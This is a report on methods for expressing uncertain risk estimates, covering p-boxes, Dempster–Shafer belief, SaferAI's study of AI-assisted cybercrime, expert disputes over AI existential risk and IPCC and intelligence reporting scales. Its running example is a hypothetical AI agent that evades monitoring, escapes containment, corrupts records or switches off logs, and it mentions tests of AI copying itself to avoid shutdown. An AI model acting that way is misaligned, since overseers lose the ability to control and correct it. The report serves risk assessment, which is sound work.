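Assuming independence is especially risky for layers of protection. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three safeguards, each of which misses 1 percent of such actions. If the misses are independent, one action in a million gets past all three. Without that assumption, the figure could be as high as one in a hundred, because the safeguards may all miss the same actions. Dependence matters much less when any one of several routes is enough to cause harm. If the agent had a second route with the same range as the first,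 the chance of harm by at least one route would be 0.2 to 29 percent if the routes were independent, and 0.1 to 32 percent with no assumption about dependence.

Assessors who can name the cause that the steps share can get a narrower range than the Fréchet bounds give. For example, they might use the upper figures for the three steps and assume an even chance that the agent can evade monitoring. They might also assume that the steps are independent once we know whether it can.

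| | Attempt | Success | Failure to contain | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can evade monitoring | 80% | 70% | 90% | 50.4% |
| Agent cannot | 20% | 10% | 70% | 1.4% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 80% | 25.9% |

The averages for the separate steps are the same as before, but the chance of all three is now 26 percent instead of 16.

Another way to handle dependence is to ask assessors for the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the correct result whether or not the steps are independent, but they are harder to estimate. In the table, an agent that attempts harm is more likely than average to be able to evade monitoring. The chance of success after an attempt is therefore 58 percent rather than the average of 40 percent, and the chance that staff then fail to contain the damage is 89 percent rather than 80 percent.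 An assessor who gave the averages instead would unknowingly arrive at 16 percent again. The running example keeps its range of 0.1 to 16 percent, which assumes that the company has good grounds for treating the steps as independent.

A credal network is a diagram of such relations. Like a Bayesian network, it has arrows from causes to their effects, but assessors can enter ranges or credal sets instead of exact probabilities. If they put the chance that the agent can evade monitoring between 10 and 50 percent and kept the other figures in the table, the network would give a 6 to 26 percent chance of all three steps happening. Large networks are harder to calculate because a program may have to search through a huge number of combinations of extreme values. Murray and colleagues considered credal networks for their own method but chose Bayesian ones, partly because calculating with imprecise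 probabilities can take so much computing.

### Probability boxes

A probability interval is about a single event, but a company also wants to know how much it might lose, and a loss can take many values. A probability box, or p-box, gives a lower and an upper probability that the loss is no greater than each possible amount. The agent's harm was either a leak costing £1 million or wrong payments costing £5 million, with wrong payments no more likely than a leak. The p-box for the year's loss is then:

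| Loss in the year | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | 99.9% |
| £1 million or less | 92% | 100% |
| £5 million or less | 100% | 100% |

The 92 percent comes from the worst case, in which the chance of harm is 16 percent and half of that is from wrong payments. Since the loss cannot fall between £1 million and £5 million, the chance of losing more than £2 million is between 0 and 8 percent. The p-box also gives a maximum expected loss of £480,000, based on a 16 percent chance of losing the first £1 million and an 8 percent chance of losing a further £4 million. The full credal set gave the same figure.

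On a graph, a p-box is a band between two rising curves. The slope of the band shows aleatory uncertainty and its width shows epistemic uncertainty, so more evidence would bring the curves together without making them vertical. The band can contain distributions that the evidence rules out. For example, a 1 percent chance of a leak and an 8 percent chance of wrong payments would fit inside the agent's p-box, although the assessors have ruled out that combination. Analysts accept this because p-boxes are usually much easier to calculate with than credal sets.

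Probability bounds analysis is a way to do arithmetic with p-boxes. Suppose another company wants to know the total cost of a data breach. Repairs are equally likely to cost £1–2 million or £3–5 million, and legal claims are equally likely to cost £0–1 million or £2–4 million. The calculation has three steps.

1. Pair each range for repairs with each range for claims, and add the ends. The totals are £1–3 million, £3–6 million, £3–6 million again, and £5–9 million.
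2. If the two costs are independent, give each pair a probability of 25 percent.
3. For any amount, add up the pairs that must exceed it and the pairs that might. No pair must exceed £6 million and one might, so the probability of a total above £6 million is 0 to 25 percent.

If the company doesn't know how the costs are related, expensive repairs might always come with expensive claims, and the range widens to 0 to 50 percent. Software does the same calculation with many more slices.

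The result always contains the true distribution if the inputs did, but it can be wider than necessary. Suppose the agent's yearly probability of an attempt, *p*, stays constant and the years are independent. The chance of an attempt next year and none the year after is *p*(1 − *p*), which lies between 0.09 and 0.25 when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5. A program that treated *p* and 1 − *p* as unrelated ranges would return the wider range of 0.05 to 0.45.

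### Sampling from distributions

Analysts in finance and nuclear power commonly use Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces each range with a probability distribution. A program randomly draws a value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the agent's three probabilities are spread evenly over their ranges and drawn independently, the average result is 3.4 percent. Only about 6 percent of the results are above 8 percent, the middle of the agent's range, because three high values rarely occur together.

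That reassuring figure comes mostly from drawing the values separately. If all three depended on how capable the agent was, they would rise and fall together, and about a quarter of the draws would exceed 8 percent. The analyst assumed an even spread and unrelated errors, neither of which was in the assessors' evidence. Sampling can still keep a long calculation usable. For ten steps, each uncertain by a factor of three, it might give a range of roughly a factor of 30 instead of 59,000, provided the errors are unrelated and tend to cancel.

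SaferAI used this method in a December 2025 study of AI-assisted cybercrime, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The study modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each, the expected yearly damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Experts estimated the chance of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded.

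The researchers first estimated the risk without AI, then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. They described ability by the hardest task the system could solve on one of two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They compared three levels: no useful AI, the best systems of October 2025, and a system that could solve every task.

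Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached took part in a Delphi study, in which people estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which alone required 50 judgments from each expert in each round. For each judgment, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles. One human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

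The team fitted a distribution to each expert's answers. For every run of the simulation, a program picked one expert at random and drew all the factors from that expert's distributions, so the views of someone who was pessimistic about everything stayed together. But the method doesn't correlate errors in separate factors within one expert's answers. Murray and colleagues also say they left out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

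Expected damage in the models was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios. The spread of the results grew with the assumed ability of the AI in almost every case, partly because the figures were larger. Dividing each distribution by the width of its middle half allows a fairer comparison. After this adjustment in the ransomware scenario, the tails of the distributions based on human experts' estimates still became heavier as the AI became more capable, meaning that extreme damage took up more of the distribution. Murray and colleagues attribute the heavier tails to the difficulty of judging abilities that nobody has yet observed. The distributions based on simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern.

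The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the humans' by no more than 6 percent on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70 percent. Multiplying the estimates together could make the humans' expected increase in total risk more than ten times the simulated experts'. Simulated experts supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, so the ranges in those results may be too narrow and too low.

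The human experts' ranges also had problems. An expert has reason to give a wider range when their best guess is far from everyone else's, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a figure a third as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first.

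### What an average of experts hides

SaferAI's final distribution is a mixture with an equal share of draws from each expert. This makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right, but it can hide disagreement. Suppose one expert puts the yearly probability of a harm at 1 percent and another at 15 percent. An equal mixture gives 8 percent, an estimate neither expert gave. An envelope shows the disagreement as a range of 1 to 15 percent. For a quantity such as yearly damage, the envelope is a p-box drawn around all the experts' distributions.

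A mixture still contains the extreme views, but common summaries can leave them out. The SaferAI charts show the mean and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the draws. Two experts out of nine supply only 22 percent of the draws, so both could expect far more damage than everyone else without affecting the top of that range.

A few extreme estimates would change the mean a great deal. If eight experts expect a yearly loss of £1 million and a ninth expects £100 million, the mean is £12 million, and 93 percent of it comes from the ninth expert. The interquartile range still starts and ends at £1 million. The human estimates in the ransomware study showed a milder form of this pattern, with a mean above the whole interquartile range. Someone who sees only the mean can't tell whether most experts expect moderate losses or a few expect extreme ones.

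High values also raise the mean within one expert's answers. For quantities, the SaferAI team used a distribution whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. With values of 0, 1 and 20, the mean is 4. If the highest value falls to 4, the mean drops to 1.3, even though the most likely value is still 1. This helps explain an odd result in the study, where AI appeared to reduce the damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought current AI tools might hinder the attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the no-AI baseline. The narrower ranges made the risk look smaller without any evidence that high losses had become less likely.

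An envelope has the opposite weakness, because one careless estimate can set either end of the range. If the expert who overlooked the baseline had given the lowest figure, it would have become the bottom of the range. Adding experts also tends to widen an envelope and never narrows it, even if the new experts all agree. An envelope is safer when assessors cannot say which expert is more credible, as long as someone checks the reasons behind the lowest and highest estimates. When assessors can justify weights, a mixture uses more of what they know.

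### Harms missing from the model

All these methods begin with a list of steps or scenarios. In the standard version of the networks that SaferAI used, an analyst adds a "leak" term, which is the probability that the harm happens by a route outside the model. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity and do not claim to have included every route. They favoured familiar kinds of attack when choosing scenarios, arguing that new kinds probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

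A kind of attack that has never happened is hard to estimate even when analysts have thought of it. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Without AI, the number of such attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero, so the analyst has to estimate an absolute number with no baseline. Murray and colleagues say that threats nobody has imagined need a different approach.

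*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem is more fundamental for advanced AI than for most technologies. A regulator who worries that a new drug may damage the liver already knows what liver damage is and how to detect it, and needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, no one has identified all the harms, and no one can assign a probability to a harm until someone has described it. Past experience is a poor guide here because people tend to assume that the worst event they know of is the worst that can happen.

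To lengthen the list, they propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The proposal is modelled on a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Separating the groups matters because writers may become attached to a frightening story, while underwriters can give it a very low probability.

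Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Their risk estimate adds up the first two kinds and leaves out the third by design. Each new scenario moves an event from the third kind to the second. In their model, an analyst who does not speculate systematically notices only some of the imagined risk. If the imagined hazards have an expected yearly loss of £100,000 and the analyst notices 30 percent of it, the estimate is £70,000 too low. This calculation assumes that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average, which nobody can check for events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what is still missing.

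Widening the range for the listed events does not solve this. The agent's upper figure of 16 percent is a limit on the chance of harm through one chain of attempt, success and failure to contain. It is a limit for all serious harm only if there are no other routes. If assessors had grounds for putting the chance of harm by an unlisted route between 0 and 5 percent, and treated that route as independent, the upper figure would rise to about 20 percent. Without such grounds, it would be 100 percent. The lower figure would stay at 0.1 percent, because other routes can only add to the chance of harm from the known chain.

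Clean trials of the whole system can provide some of those grounds, because Walley's bounds do not depend on a complete list of harms. But the tester still has to recognise a harm when it happens. For example, an agent that slowly corrupted a company's records could pass thousands of one-hour trials before anyone compared the records with a backup.

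## Belief, plausibility and experts who disagree

For some hazards there are no trials to count and no chain of steps that everyone accepts, so expert judgment is almost the only evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an extreme case. In 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Half were "skeptics", mostly superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events such as elections, and half were "concerned" domain experts. The skeptics' median estimate began at 0.1 percent and the concerned group's at 25 percent. By the end, these had moved only to 0.12 and 20 percent.

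A range from 0.12 to 20 percent would show this disagreement but not the reasons for it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) suspects that some of the disagreement comes from imprecise language. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Lohn proposes asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and of the evidence against one separately. The mathematics comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which the statistician Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book.

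### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Imagine a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. Lohn points out that three different numbers could describe your view of the next roll:

- Only one side definitely has a star, so your belief in a star is 1/6.
- Four sides could have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
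- One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so you might estimate its probability as 1/3.

Belief is the share of the evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is the share that does not contradict it. In the general theory, an analyst divides a total weight of 1 among sets of outcomes. Here "star" gets 1/6, "blank" gets 2/6 and the set "star or blank" gets the remaining 3/6, because the hidden sides could show either. Belief in a claim is the total weight of the sets that lie entirely inside it, and plausibility is the total weight of the sets that overlap it.

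For a yes-or-no question, Lohn writes the weights as a triplet of certainty for, certainty against and ignorance, which add up to 1. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The AI agent with a 0.1 to 16 percent chance of serious harm would have the triplet [0.001, 0.84, 0.159]. In simple cases like these, belief and plausibility equal lower and upper probability, though Lohn warns that they can differ once someone combines conflicting sources.

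The third number lets an expert give weak support to a claim without supporting its opposite. Suppose a witness who is 80 percent reliable accuses a suspect. The accusation gives a belief of 0.8 in the suspect's guilt and 0 in their innocence, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right person.

Ignorance about the die is easy to measure because everyone knows it has six sides. Lohn suggests asking experts what fraction they have of the information needed for an assessment. But nobody knows how much there is to know about advanced AI, so two experts with the same knowledge could give very different figures. Plausibility is also high for any claim that nobody has investigated, and it is 1 when there is no evidence. Lohn thinks that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may lead to more aggressive policy, but a government that responded to plausibility alone would focus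 mainly on the hazards it had studied least.

### What an expert might mean by 25 percent

An expert who says "25 percent" could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0]. This expert claims to know everything relevant and thinks the rest is chance, as when rolling a die known to have stars on a quarter of its sides. Belief, plausibility and probability are then all 0.25.

The same answer could also mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. This expert has almost no evidence, but a quarter of it points towards catastrophe. Belief is only 0.001, while plausibility is 0.997. Lohn also considers a third possibility, [0.25, 0, 0.75]. Here the expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, and uses the word "probability" to mean belief. A policymaker who hears only "25 percent" cannot tell these three experts apart, even though the first thinks further research would be pointless and the second thinks nearly all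 of it remains to be done.

### Combining two experts

Suppose two independent experts say they are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. An analyst has to decide how to assign the remaining 85 and 80 percent before combining their answers.

If the remainder is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so belief in a catastrophe is 0.32. The plausibility of a catastrophe is 1, because neither expert has offered any evidence against it. Belief rises with every expert added, and ten experts who were each 15 percent certain would produce a belief of 0.80. That makes sense if each has separate evidence, but if all ten had read the same article, the calculation would count it ten times.

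If the remainder is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts' answers partly conflict. The analyst multiplies each part of one answer by each part of the other:

| | Second expert: catastrophe, 0.20 | Second expert: no catastrophe, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe, 0.15 | 0.03 (agree) | 0.12 (conflict) |
| First expert: no catastrophe, 0.85 | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 (agree) |

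The conflict adds up to 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and divides everything else by the remaining 0.71. Belief and plausibility are then both 0.042, because neither expert admitted any ignorance. Yager's rule instead adds the conflict to ignorance. The combined triplet is then [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32.

Discarding conflict is reasonable when the conflicting combinations are impossible. Suppose a second witness, who is 75 percent reliable, accuses a different suspect of the same murder, and there was only one killer. The chance that both witnesses are reliable would ordinarily be 0.60, but they cannot both be right. Dempster's rule removes that case and rescales the others, which gives a belief of 0.5 that the first suspect is guilty and 0.375 that the second is, with 0.125 left for ignorance.

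The result for the two experts is harder to defend. Their estimates of 15 and 20 percent combine to give 4.2 percent. Lohn explains that each expert independently supplies strong evidence against a catastrophe, and notes that Bayes' theorem gives the same figure. But the theorem gives it only if everyone started at 50 percent, so that an estimate of 20 percent is evidence against a catastrophe. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the starting point matters more than either expert's opinion. If everyone had started at 1 percent, the same estimate would be evidence for a catastrophe, and two independent experts who had reached 15 and 20 percent would together justify a probability of about 81 percent.

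Yager's rule has a different problem, which is that it can treat people who agree as if they were in conflict. Suppose two people examine a coin and both conclude that it is fair. Each assigns [0.5, 0.5, 0] to heads, tails and ignorance, and the rule combines these into [0.25, 0.25, 0.5]. The rule has turned aleatory uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, even though the two people agree completely and know all there is to know about the coin.

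The order in which experts' judgments are combined can also change the result. If one expert is certain of a catastrophe and another is certain there will be none, Yager's rule gives complete ignorance, and adding a third expert who is certain of a catastrophe then gives a belief of 1 in a catastrophe. Combining the two experts who agree, then adding the dissenter, gives complete ignorance.

### Zadeh's two doctors

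The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. A second is 99 percent sure of concussion and also gives a 1 percent chance of a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales the remainder, so belief in a tumour becomes 1 even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.0001 in a tumour and assigns the rest to ignorance.

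Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that its result follows from the doctors' figures. Each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis no chance, so if both are perfectly reliable, only the tumour is left. The mistake was to treat them as perfectly reliable when they contradict each other so strongly. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90 percent reliable and moves a tenth of each opinion to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.01 in a tumour and 0.47 in each of the other two diagnoses.

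Lohn adjusts the two AI experts' estimates in the same way, treating each expert as 30 percent reliable. Their triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The conflict falls from 0.29 to 0.026, so it hardly matters which rule the analyst uses to combine them.

Both rules assume independent evidence. When experts have read the same material and interpreted it differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling. For two experts, this means multiplying their corresponding weights, taking the square root of each product and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the two gave identical triplets, pooling would leave them unchanged, while Dempster's rule would count the evidence twice.

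| Treatment of the remaining 85 and 80 percent | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

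A range that simply covered both original estimates would run from 15 to 20 percent. The methods in the table give belief values from 3 to 32 percent and plausibility values from 4.2 to 100 percent, depending on the analyst's choices. Lohn calls these varied and sometimes strange results an important shortcoming. A combined figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also publishes each expert's triplet, the assumed reliability and the combination rule.

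### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by dividing the certainty for an outcome by the sum of the certainties for and against it, or C/(C + N). This leaves out the third number. For the die it gives 1/3, which is a good estimate if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

The formula is much less convincing when ignorance is high. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the result depends on only four thousandths of the total weight, and moving one thousandth from "against" to "for" would double the probability from 25 to 50 percent. For an expert with a little evidence for catastrophe and none against, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], the formula gives 100 percent. It is undefined for [0, 0, 1], because it would divide zero by zero.

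An alternative is the pignistic rule, which Philippe Smets named after the Latin word for a wager. It splits the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] it gives 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499, almost double the 0.25 from Lohn's formula. The ratio is even larger for the AI agent, where Lohn's formula gives about 0.12 percent and the pignistic rule gives 8 percent.

According to a footnote in the brief, ignorance has the effect of a 50–50 starting opinion. Dempster's rule does not support that description of the formula. Using the rule to combine [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] with a 50–50 opinion, [0.5, 0.5, 0], gives 0.4995. Evidence this weak should hardly move someone who started at 50 percent, and certainly not to 25 percent.

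The pignistic rule is not neutral either. Like Laplace's rule, it gives 50 percent for any yes-or-no question when there is no evidence, and its answer depends on how finely the assessors divide the outcomes. Either conversion adds an assumption about the missing evidence that the triplet was meant to exclude.

### What divided the skeptics and the concerned group

Lohn uses the formula to show that the skeptics and the concerned group could in principle have the same belief in a catastrophe. The skeptics' 0.1 percent could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the concerned group's 25 percent from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they do not know. The example depends heavily on the formula, because the pignistic rule turns the same triplets into probabilities of 25 and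 50 percent. Also, nobody asked the participants for triplets.

What the two groups said suggests that they disagreed about much more than wording. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Lohn infers that the concerned group had high certainty for a catastrophe and the skeptics had high certainty against it. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. Lohn thinks this may mean that the groups handled ignorance differently, but no one can measure that difference without asking them.

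The groups agreed that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the skeptics and 88 percent for the concerned group. They differed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Their median probabilities for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics.

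Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. They had deliberately recruited people who strongly disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

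A lower estimate did not always mean less concern. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes a skeptic who saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die, because both were far too high.

### Are such estimates good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on these figures at all. Their objection is partly political. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification, and "an expert said 10 percent" is not enough. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a number to someone who doubts it.

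One way to estimate a probability is to count similar events, as car insurers do. Extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. Another way is to calculate from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because scientists have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

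That leaves the forecaster's track record, which cannot show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. In a thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet with a standard scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better.

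Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why estimates may be too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some scoring methods impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. Combining forecasts does not help if most forecasters share a bias. Discussion does not seem to resolve disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in an earlier and larger tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

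These objections apply to many ranges as well as to single numbers. If no one can justify 0.12 percent or 20 percent, writing "0.12 to 20 percent" does not justify either figure. Triplets have the same problem, since experts would have to invent two numbers instead of one. Lohn accepts that policymakers should be as skeptical of experts' opinions about the strength of the evidence as they are of the experts' probabilities.

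But the argument does not rule out every range. If there are no similar events, no theory and no way to identify the best forecasters, the evidence is compatible with a very wide range of probabilities, and an assessor can say so without claiming the knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing. They also rely on a range themselves when they advise governments to choose policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Someone has to decide which estimates belong in that range. A commenter on the essay asked why the policies should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

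Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this in a footnote that puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That political principle is defensible, but it does not follow from the unreliability of the estimates. Someone with a different view of government could accept everything they say about forecasting and still want precautions against the upper end of the range.

A range from almost zero to almost one is honest but gives a government little help in choosing between policies. How far the objection applies to narrower ranges depends on the evidence behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the lack of similar events is a matter of degree, and they support forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build a relevant track record. The AI agent's range is also easier to check than an estimate of extinction risk. A regulator who doubts the 80 percent upper limit on how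 often staff would fail to contain the damage can ask for the company's records of earlier software faults. The concerned group's 20 percent is supported by arguments that can be examined, but not by records of that kind.

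## Formats for reporting a range and the evidence behind it

A regulator who receives the range "0.1 to 16 percent" can check it only if the assessors explain how they arrived at each end. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and food safety assessors have written rules for reporting uncertain judgments to people who did not make them. The rules differ mainly in whether assessors account for missing evidence by widening the probability range or by giving a separate rating.

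### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) provides one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. The likelihood scale expresses probabilities in words. The table shows it beside the scale that US intelligence agencies use.

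| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
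| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

The IPCC's terms overlap, so anything "exceptionally unlikely" is also "unlikely". The AI agent's range of 0.1 to 16 percent fits within "unlikely" but within no narrower term. An author can therefore describe the agent accurately in one word, whereas the UK scale requires an arbitrary choice among four categories. But "unlikely" is equally true of a one-in-a-billion hazard. Using it raises the upper end of the agent's range from 16 to 33 percent and drops the lower end. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an explicit range, such as 90 to 95 percent, wherever authors have enough information to give one. They also forbid authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that nobody knows. An assessor who reported Laplace's 50 percent for an untested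 system would be doing the same thing.

Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". To choose one, authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Confidence increases with evidence and agreement, but no formula determines the level, and a confidence level is not a probability. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two judgments, without a confidence level.

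Authors normally give either a likelihood or a confidence level, not both, because likelihood terms are meant for findings in which they already have high or very high confidence. The agent's assessors do not have that much confidence, because nobody has seen the whole chain of events. They could still give their range and state their confidence in it: "The yearly probability of serious harm is between 0.1 and 16 percent (low confidence)."

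That sentence keeps the full original range and adds a warning about it. The confidence rating has to be attached to a specific claim, not just to the name of a hazard, because assessors can always raise their confidence by claiming less. The same team might have high confidence that the probability is below 33 percent, low confidence that it is below 16 percent, and very low confidence that it is below 1 percent.

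The guidance usefully recommends rating causes and effects separately in a chain of events. In the earlier calculation with a shared cause, an agent able to evade monitoring had a 70 percent chance of getting past the controls once it made an attempt, and staff then had a 90 percent chance of failing to contain the damage. Assessors might be fairly sure of the resulting 63 percent chance of uncontained damage and still have almost no idea whether the agent has the ability to evade monitoring. Merging the two judgments into one rating would hide their confidence in the 63 percent.

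Authors must write a "traceable account" in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement behind each main finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view and then report ranges that are too narrow.

IPCC authors now rely heavily on confidence terms. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three special reports that followed the fifth assessment, found that the marked increase in these terms in earlier reports had continued. It also notes a complaint that the distinctions between the IPCC's uncertainty scales remain unclear. *Medium confusion*, a commentary from the international research network Future Earth, also says that using several scales sometimes causes confusion. A confidence level alone gives no probability, so readers cannot use it to compare how likely two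 hazards are.

### Two sentences in US intelligence reports

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets standards for analysts across the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually cited as ICD 203, requires them to express likelihood with the terms in the right half of the table. These bands do not overlap, so the agent causes the same trouble as on a risk matrix. Its range covers "almost no chance" and most of "very unlikely", and the part from 0.1 to 1 percent lies below the bottom of the scale. An analyst who chose the more cautious term might write:

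> The agent is very unlikely to cause serious harm this year. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has observed the full sequence of events.

The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, and explains only that this is to avoid confusion. Someone who reads "we have low confidence that harm is very unlikely" may, for example, conclude that harm is fairly likely.

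The analyst's version omits both ends of the range, and readers cannot tell from "low" how far off the estimate might be. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of the directive called for confidence levels without defining them, and agencies ended up using the term inconsistently. The 2015 version lists what confidence may depend on, such as the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic, but it still does not define the difference between high and low confidence.

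The directive gives stronger guidance on explaining the reasons for uncertainty. Under it, analysts should name the causes of their uncertainty, state the assumptions they use to fill gaps in the evidence, and explain what would follow if those assumptions were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change the level of uncertainty. For the agent, one indicator might be an attempt to switch off the company's activity logs during testing. Naming it helps managers, who couldn't tell from a percentage or a confidence level what to watch for.

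### How readers interpret the words

The two official scales sometimes use different terms for the same probability. A 15 percent chance is "very unlikely" in an intelligence report but "unlikely" in an IPCC climate report. A 40 percent chance is "unlikely" in the intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in the IPCC report.

Most readers have neither table in front of them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues have found that readers assign very different numbers to the IPCC's terms. Mastrandrea and colleagues acknowledge that readers may also interpret a term differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. "Unlikely" may suggest one probability for a heavy shower and another for a hurricane. This is awkward for a risk register, where every likelihood appears next to a severity.

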